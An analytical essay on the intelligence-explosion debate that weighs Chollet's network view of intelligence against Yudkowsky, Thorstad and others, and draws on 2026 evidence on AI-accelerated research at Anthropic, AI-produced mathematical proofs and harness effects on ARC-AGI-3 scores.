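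The new definition also locates intelligence in the learner and discounts what the learner was given. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that brains are only modules in a larger system. He kept his conclusion, though. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he again objected that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on an implicit definition of intelligence. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes another weakness in current systems: changing the names of people or places in a question can make a language model do much worse.

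### Geniuses, chimpanzees and Kasparov

Chollet argues that the brain does not determine what a person can achieve. If it did, he says, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. He adds that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that a machine with a superhuman brain, living a human life today, would probably achieve no more than a clever human.

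The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response, which Yudkowsky quotes, was "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky answers that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Nor could it have contained a complicated new mechanism, because reproduction shuffles genes. If a mechanism needs ten separate genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten (0.5¹⁰ is 1/1,024). Natural selection has little effect on such a rare combination, so complicated mechanisms end up shared by the whole species. The differences among people are therefore small compared with the differences possible among minds, and we can't infer from them what a much larger or faster mind would do.

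Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence should first check whether the same argument would rule out human beings. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket. Someone who had seen only chimpanzees might have wrongly concluded that brains make little difference.

The test works well against Chollet's statement that intelligence depends on its situation, since this was just as true of chimpanzees and did not stop people from surpassing them. But people differ from chimpanzees both in their brains and in having a cumulative culture, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. For most of human history, people with brains much like ours built no rockets either. Perhaps a modest change in the brain allowed people to build up culture, and culture accounts for nearly all the rest of the difference.

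That explanation leaves two possibilities for a machine with a better brain than ours. It might make possible a new way of accumulating knowledge, with effects as large as those of culture. Or the important step may have been learning to accumulate knowledge at all, in which case a better brain would only speed up something people already do. The example of chimpanzees doesn't settle which is right, but it shows that we can't rule out the first by citing human geniuses.

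Yudkowsky also disputes the assumption that a large network will always outdo an individual. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that people combine their intelligence very inefficiently, because speech carries so little information between brains.

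One game is not much evidence about groups in general, and Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents. But the result fits the paper-plane experiment, in which having more people to copy did not help. It is another reason not to judge humanity by adding up brains, as Kurzweil did.

Kasparov's win matters because Chollet's argument against an explosion relies on the network. Chollet says that no person could design a superhuman AI alone, because it will take the whole of civilisation a long time. He adds that the AI, once it exists, will be no more able than one of us to design something greater than itself. Yudkowsky points out that if this were true of every problem, no single program could have gone beyond what all human players had learned about chess or Go. Chollet would need to explain why designing AI is different.

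The network view itself also raises a difficulty for Chollet's argument. He compares the future AI with one person, but a defender of the network view, especially, should not assume that it would work alone. Its owners could run thousands of copies, which could share results, keep records and divide up the work. The right comparison would then be between a network of machines and a network of people. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that it matters little whether we picture a hundred agents or one, provided they pursue their goals coherently.

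### Does improvement feed on itself?

Even a network of machines would improve explosively only if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier. The outcome depends heavily on how much easier the next one becomes. In the table, I stands for a system's ability, however we measure it.

| If the speed of improvement is proportional to | ability grows |
|---|---|
| log I | barely faster than in a straight line |
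| I | exponentially, doubling at regular intervals |
| I² | hyperbolically, heading for infinity by a fixed date |

The first row comes from a blog post at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Its author thinks it very plausible that designing machines is like chess, where adding computing power brings diminishing improvements. In that case, the machine would improve itself constantly, but doubling the time it spent would only slightly more than double its ability. So Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

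Chollet goes further in *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), where he describes an AI whose research speeds up with every discovery but whose discoveries become less and less important. If each discovery is worth half as much as the last, their total value can never exceed twice that of the first, so the speed-up has a ceiling. Because the value of each new discovery keeps halving, the machine's progress, "like that of a frustrated grad student", eventually slows almost to nothing.

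To show that discoveries lose value like this, Chollet simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty. A series of researchers then picked the best ones they had time for. On average the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. He calls this an exponential fall, but the first drop is 61 per cent and the second only 21 per cent. More importantly, the decline is unavoidable if the number of discoveries is fixed and researchers always take the best first.

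He recognises that new ideas can open new fields, but argues that those get harder to find too. He also accepts that progress could be exponential for a time if enough big discoveries were left. His model therefore implies that an explosion would eventually stop, but not whether it would stop before or after the machine had far surpassed us. Yudkowsky compares this kind of reassurance to pointing out that a supernova is not infinitely hot.

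The historical record is also hard to interpret. Chollet argues that science has advanced at a roughly constant rate, since physics made no more progress in 1950–2000 than in 1900–1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracies, without giving evidence that they are the cause. He offers the exponential growth of the world economy as a counterexample to linear progress in general. But economic growth is a different measure from the importance of discoveries, which Chollet is judging and which is partly a matter of opinion. The economy also grows when more people are working.

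Chollet says that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, just enough to keep progress steady as discoveries became harder. If so, the supply of researchers has limited science, an implication he doesn't stress. A machine that could do research would change that supply, because its owners could copy it much faster than people can train scientists.

In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) draws roughly this conclusion while agreeing with much of the network view. He accepts that people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone, and mentions the sad life of William James Sidis, a famous prodigy. But he argues that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. He also thinks science is already accelerating, because advances in physics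 lead to better computers, which help us do more physics. He expects this to continue through better tools, without a single genius machine.

Barak's position shows that the network view is compatible with rapid progress. If intelligence belongs to a civilisation, an intelligence explosion might happen at the level of the civilisation.

### Thorstad's case for slow growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against an explosion without relying on the network view. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only whether they would then improve fast enough for long enough. Even if their intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Defenders of an explosion often have faster growth in mind. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence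 doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad says that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in far more money and people, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Machines might be better researchers than we are, but they too would find good ideas increasingly hard to come by.

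Energy, materials and the laws of physics set limits as well, and a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

When p is 0.9, even an infinite s makes the whole only ten times faster.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still have to wait for ordinary computers, and guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster. By this formula, p would have to be about 0.98, so waiting for computers and everything else that faster brains don't speed up could take only 2 per cent of the time that AI research takes now. This seems optimistic, though he also expects the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. Even if p were only 0.8, their work would go five times faster. Other bottlenecks would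 limit the gain from faster brains, but they don't support Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in the ratings of chess and Go programs. Whether the gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. A program that gains rating points at a steady rate is therefore increasing its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially, which gives Thorstad the exponentially growing measure he asks his opponents for. Few people would say that a program with ten times the odds is ten times as intelligent, but rating points aren't obviously the right unit either. The example shows that it means little to say that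 intelligence has doubled.

Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the positive case for an explosion. David Chalmers argues that more intelligence brings proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design such machines. A defender of the learning claim could also make this second point, since designing a computer takes particular knowledge as well as a good brain.

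### AI research at Anthropic

The dispute began when no AI system could do much AI research. By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of it, and most of the figures on how much come from the AI companies themselves. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* summarises what Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in June. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing four times as much work with AI as without it. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research work, a figure based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

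These are all self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges that its productivity figures probably overstate the real gain. People are poor at judging how much faster a tool makes them, and writing more code does not necessarily produce better AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had already concluded in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions.

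The best outside evidence came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It measured how quickly the models' scores on a combined index of tests were rising, rather than counting code. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the speed-up.

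Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed, with considerable uncertainty, about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Estimates have gone up as they have included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that only six weeks earlier, the technical report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later report for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it covers models that Anthropic had not yet released.

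There are reasons for caution about METR's result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models. METR itself warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later one look faster than it was.

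The index covers tasks whose results, like those of a Go game, are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. Anthropic's most striking demonstration, in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, has a similar limitation. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, and the agents came close to a complete solution in a total of 800 hours, but people had chosen the problem for them.

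If METR is even roughly right, Chollet's fourth premise is doubtful. He predicted that better brains would "not qualitatively affect" the pace at which civilisation improves its tools. A near-doubling in one year, mostly because of AI, does not fit the steady line he described, although the same scores might show a larger or smaller change on a different index. The near-doubling also suggests that the researchers' own thinking and coding had been slowing progress to some extent, since otherwise help with them would have made little difference.

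Bottlenecks are visible in the same data, however. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. If that estimate were true and accounted for the whole 1.9-fold increase, then by the formula above, only about half of the work of improving a model would have become faster. The other half might be waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

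Progress can also speed up without exploding. If each round of gains is a fixed fraction of the last, the gains add up to a finite total, as in Dickens and Flynn's model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If sustaining it requires each gain to produce another of equal size, each gain now produces one only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large. One unit of progress from outside would then grow to a total of 1.11 to 1.25 units. Naam stresses that he could be wrong and that the data are poor, and he published his estimate before METR's report.

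Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Thorstad's reply to Chalmers applies to any extrapolation from these figures, because one fast year can't show that growth will stay fast through many rounds of improvement.

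Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. At Anthropic in 2026 it was a company of people, models and computers rather than Claude, since staff used the models mainly as assistants. The claim that intelligence belongs to networks describes this case well, yet the system still sped up. A defender of the network view can say that Claude did not build its successor on its own. But the people's share of the work could shrink until the network consisted almost entirely of machines, and the network view does not rule that out.

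## Language models trained on the written record

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but language models, which can draft a contract or explain a disease, learned from text that people wrote. That makes them the clearest case in AI of ability that comes from a network of people. It is less clear whether they can do more than pass on what those people already knew.

### How a program learns from other people's sentences

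Developers start with a huge collection of writing, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A computer then repeats these steps:

1. It gives the model a passage that breaks off partway through.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The computer looks up the token the writer actually used. If the model gave it probability p, the error is −ln p, which is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.
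4. It slightly adjusts the model's billions of numbers to make that error smaller.

Suppose a textbook says that a surveyor 100 metres from the point directly below a hilltop sees the top at an angle of 30 degrees, so the height in metres is about... A model that can work out 100 × tan 30° will put most of its probability on 58, while one that has learned only that a number comes next will spread its guesses over hundreds of numbers. Over many such passages, training favours whatever improves the predictions, including something like trigonometry, although nobody programs it in.

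The same model trained on random letters would learn only that every letter is equally likely. The trigonometry a language model learns comes from its training text, which contains it because people spent centuries working it out. The learning claim is about brains, but the way language models are trained almost guarantees that its counterpart is true of them.

The models also need far more text than a person does. GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens. Griffiths calculates that someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would take more than 5,000 years to say that many words.

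### A library or an agent?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it is a mistake to think of these models as individual intelligent agents. It compares them with writing and print, which let people use what others have found out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which summarise and reorganise information. For example, a baker can respond to a bad harvest abroad without hearing about it, because the price of flour has gone up. The price leaves out nearly everything about the harvest but is still useful. On this view, a language model is a similarly incomplete but useful summary of human writing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author of the paper, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" in a blog post (Shalizi, 2025).

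According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, as well as the workers whose ratings helped train the model. This is mostly a claim about where the model's ability came from, though it sounds like the ownership claim. The surveyor also depends on thousands of dead mathematicians, but we still say she measured the hill. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, add that someone with the right access can trace a model's output back to particular source texts. That would show which writers influenced the answer, but not that they are the ones giving it.

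Farrell and colleagues' better argument is that large models, unlike people and other animals, don't perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas or set themselves new goals. They also think that the models have no conception of truth and falsity, and that making the models bigger won't help. But they accept that some future artificial system could have these capacities.

If this view is right, models should be most accurate in situations that are common in their training text and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, because they are trained to reduce their average error. If 99 per cent of the text is about common situations, reducing the error there by 0.1 improves the average as much as reducing the error in the rare situations by 9.9. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

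However, Farrell and colleagues also expect models to find patterns across human knowledge that no person has noticed, so their view allows for models producing something new. On a stricter version, which I'll call the pure transmission account, models only pass on what people have already put into the record. This version is easier to test, and an episode in October 2025 seemed to support it.

An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, which was a useful literature search but not new mathematics.

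### Copies of copies

If models depend on human writing, they should get worse when they learn from one another instead. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a million, and a model that reproduces this frequency writes a million passages to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. If none does, a successor that learns only frequencies from those passages can't recover it. After five rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to about 73 per cent. Common facts survive much longer, so the writing becomes more uniform.

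Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of degradation, which they called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each model on the output of the one before, and rare material tended to disappear first. That same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models could avoid collapse if researchers kept the original human text and added the generated text to it. In the calculation above, the human passages would then still contain the fact at every round.

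The loss resembles the one in Henrich's model of Tasmania, where a skill declines through imperfect copying unless some learners improve on it. Text generated by a model does not help offset the loss if nothing separates the good ideas in it from the mistakes. But if something outside the model can separate them, the model may learn things from its own output that were not in the human text.

### Practice with an answer key

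Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, let it write many attempts, and adjust the model so that whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will give it about ten correct solutions to learn from, even if no person has written any of them.

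This method works only if the model can already find some proofs, though. A proof of only 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, is one of about 10⁹⁴ possible strings, so a program writing at random would practically never find it and would have nothing to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, but a language model first has to learn from human text what a plausible proof looks like.

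In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the general model drew on advances in reinforcement learning and had no internet access or other tools. OpenAI did not publish enough to show how much of the result came from trial and error rather than text. Olympiad problems also don't test the pure transmission account very well, because people already know how to solve them.

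### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test made up entirely of unsolved problems, so there were no solutions to copy. Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with Erdős from the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

In the test described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works without human help or an internet connection, but has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

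Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, in a run that cost roughly $20,000. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the setup. Epoch doesn't count these less systematic attempts towards the score (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Including the first run, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000. In the table, "graph" means a network of points and links.

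| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | colouring infinite graphs | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | graphs that must contain every tree of a given size | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
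| 571 | how many links a graph can have without containing a given pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is only 7. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in such a set of n numbers. He conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like for large enough sets, so the conjecture is false.

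Astra's proofs are enough to refute the pure transmission account. No solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, and Lean accepted the proofs, so Astra wasn't repeating a published answer. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom also think its four proofs for problem 126 contain three distinct arguments.

They are more cautious about whether the solutions contain significant new ideas. A small change to existing methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and experts need time to tell whether that is what happened. For problem 1, Astra used linear algebra, a standard part of mathematics. Farrell and colleagues could say that it found an unnoticed connection in what people had already written, as they expected models to do. That is a fair defence, but a model that can do this is much less like a library catalogue. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs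 from known techniques, and we don't usually conclude that they are only passing on their culture.

The failures fit the prediction about new situations better. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none. But failing on a hard problem doesn't show that a model is limited to its training text, since generations of mathematicians had failed on these problems too. Some attempts may also have failed because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

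The score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### What outsiders have checked

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts by a model OpenAI had not made public. The company had given it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That total makes the result more informative than a list of successes, but OpenAI chose which results to publish and reportedly withheld the prompts.

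Many of the manuscripts remain unverified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean would catch such an error in a proof, but it can't check whether the statement being proved matches the problem people wanted solved, or whether the result matters.

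AI systems have also produced results on three of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The checks on these results differ a good deal.

In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up". OpenAI's result is for a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. Until somebody resolves the mismatch, the paper is a risky guide to how the model reached its result.

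OpenAI next claimed, in October, that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. By 10 November, five outside physicists on a committee convened by OpenAI were satisfied. They checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was still unpublished. The result covers only the first half of the prize problem.

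The best-checked of the three is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. The certificate does not cover Alpöge's further claim to have proved a more general version. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the prize was still undecided and that no human fully understood the proof.

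This was joint work, and it relied on earlier mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace that step, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits he isn't yet an expert in Claude's part. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than Epoch's runs are, although it is far more important.

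The Yang–Mills proof also built on human work, the techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, guesses that the unsolved half of the problem is "pretty far off", because there is no similar earlier work to build on. If he is right, models can go beyond the written record, but not yet very far. A solution within a year or two that owed little to earlier work would be strong evidence against this.

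### Ten Balabans

Witten also said that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. His remark shows how much human progress depends on the number of such people, which fits Griffiths's explanation of culture as a way around each person's limited time, computation and communication.

A human life lasts less than a million hours, so we have to learn quickly. Our ancestors had to recognise a tiger without first seeing thousands of examples. We also need methods that fit in one brain. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but a table of the shortest solutions would be gigantic. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, with methods that fit into a short booklet that others can learn from.

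Under these limits, a population can reach conclusions that none of its members could reach alone. Griffiths describes how this might work by analogy with a particle filter, a method for dividing a large calculation among many small processors:

1. Each person holds one theory.
2. A new observation fits some of the theories better than others.
3. People in the next generation are more likely to learn from those whose theories fitted it well.
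4. After many observations, the share of people who hold a theory approximates its probability given all the evidence, even though nobody has seen all of it.

This is a good case for a claim, like Turing's, about who inquiry belongs to. But it describes a way around limits that a machine may not have.

A language model can learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and from experience that many copies gather at the same time. Copying the model's file also passes on everything it has learned. Balaban could teach his methods only to people with years to spend on them, whereas a company can start ten copies of its best model for mathematics within a day. The copies can also produce different work, as Astra's different proofs of one theorem show. In Henrich's model, progress depends on this kind of variation.

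Computation remains limited, although money can buy more of it. All of Astra's failed attempts in the benchmark run ended because the budget ran out. The models also still have trouble communicating with people. The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and a mathematician who wants to learn from it still has only one brain and a short life. If machines produce more of the discoveries, people may need teachers and textbooks as much as ever to learn about them.

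### Where an ability came from and where it is now

Astra could not have learned to prove theorems without centuries of work by mathematicians, but Epoch ran it without an internet connection, and none of those mathematicians took part. It did have the library of papers, but Adamczewski and Bloom mention that similar access made no difference to how many problems the models solved in tests on a different set of open conjectures. The model seems to have already learned most of what it needed, just as the surveyor would still know trigonometry on a desert island.

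An ability can therefore originate in a network and later belong to one system. Farrell and colleagues are right about the origin, which is why the learning claim fits language models so well. The ownership claim needs more support than that origin, and for Astra's proofs, a defender could cite the people who wrote the Lean software and chose the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test doesn't measure the ability to choose questions, and that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Astra therefore hasn't shown that it can find good questions, but this doesn't make the people who posed the problems joint authors of the proofs.

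For human-level AI, how an ability arose matters mainly as a guide to building it. The owner of a trained model can save a copy and run it years later, even if everyone whose writing it learned from has died. Its knowledge would be out of date, but it would still have the skills it had learned.

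## AI models with tools and in groups

A saved copy of a language model keeps its skills, but its results also depend on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees at each step, which tools it has and what it can remember. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent on a test with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same test with another.

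### One model with two memories

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games leave out the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on, so training on large amounts of text should help less than usual. The score compares how many moves a player needs on each level with how many a typical successful person needed.

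The billions of numbers that make up a model stay the same during the test. Anything the model remembers about a game must therefore be in the text that the harness sends it. ARC Prize's standard harness works as follows:

1. It sends the model the current state of the game and a record of earlier moves and replies.
2. The model reasons in private, then replies with a move and any notes it wants to keep.
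3. The harness adds the reply to the record and throws the private reasoning away.
4. When the record grows beyond 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part.

The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built to manage its own models' memory. It keeps the private reasoning at step 3, and at step 4 it condenses the old material instead of dropping it. The run with the better score also cost less, about $18,800 instead of $26,100. Astra hardly needed lengthy reasoning with this harness, scoring 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on the setting.

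ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and Astra was good at it. In one game it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for lengthening one coloured mechanism and shortening another.

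The standard harness is fair for comparing models with each other, but less fair for comparing them with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. In that respect, the second harness is closer to the test they took.

François Chollet, who used the network view to argue against an intelligence explosion, co-founded ARC Prize. When OpenAI complained about the standard harness in July, he accepted part of the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that this might make comparisons between companies less even.

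### What does the 99.9 per cent belong to?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an "assembled system" scored 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. Barack and Jaegle could make a similar argument, since they attribute intelligence to an agent-in-context. Astra needed the harness to get this score, but the harness would score nothing without a model, so we still need to know how much each contributes.

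ARC Prize changed the harness and kept the model. The informative control is to run a much weaker model in the same harness. If that model also scored close to 100 per cent, the games would be easy for almost anything with a good memory. If it scored far lower, Astra's own ability would explain most of the difference between the two models.

OpenAI had already run nearly the same control with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old material. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) made a similar comparison with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games.

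| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, old material summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 public games | 9.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The benefit in the Gemini figures is larger than usual because Lencevicius chose games on which the two harnesses were already known to give very different results. Sol's result is more useful here. A better memory nearly tripled its score, but Sol still scored far below Astra, and lower even than Astra with the worse memory.

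If we overlook the difference in games, going from Sol with the standard harness to Astra with the better one adds 86.6 points. If we change the harness first, it accounts for 25.0 points and the model for 61.6. If we change the model first, it accounts for 49.4 points and the harness for 37.2. So we can't attribute a fixed share of the 99.9 per cent to the harness, because the value of a good memory depends on the model that uses it. In either order, the better model accounts for more than half of the improvement.

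Another reason to credit Astra with the score is that the second harness keeps Astra's own reasoning and a condensed record of the model's game, and adds no knowledge of how to play. The harness is therefore more like Inga's memory than like a colleague who helps her find the museum. We can say that Astra solved the games, provided we add that it needed to remember what it had worked out.

### Looking things up and writing programs

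Lencevicius also tested when a poor memory matters. He showed a fact to GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, took it through some routine steps, and then asked a question that depended on the fact and had ten possible answers. When Luna could see the whole history, it was right in all 200 trials. When the harness had dropped the fact, it was right in 15, about what guessing would give. But when Luna could look the fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200.

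This is a precise example of the support claim. Luna depended on its surroundings but could replace one kind of support with another, just as Otto could manage without his notebook in a town full of signs.

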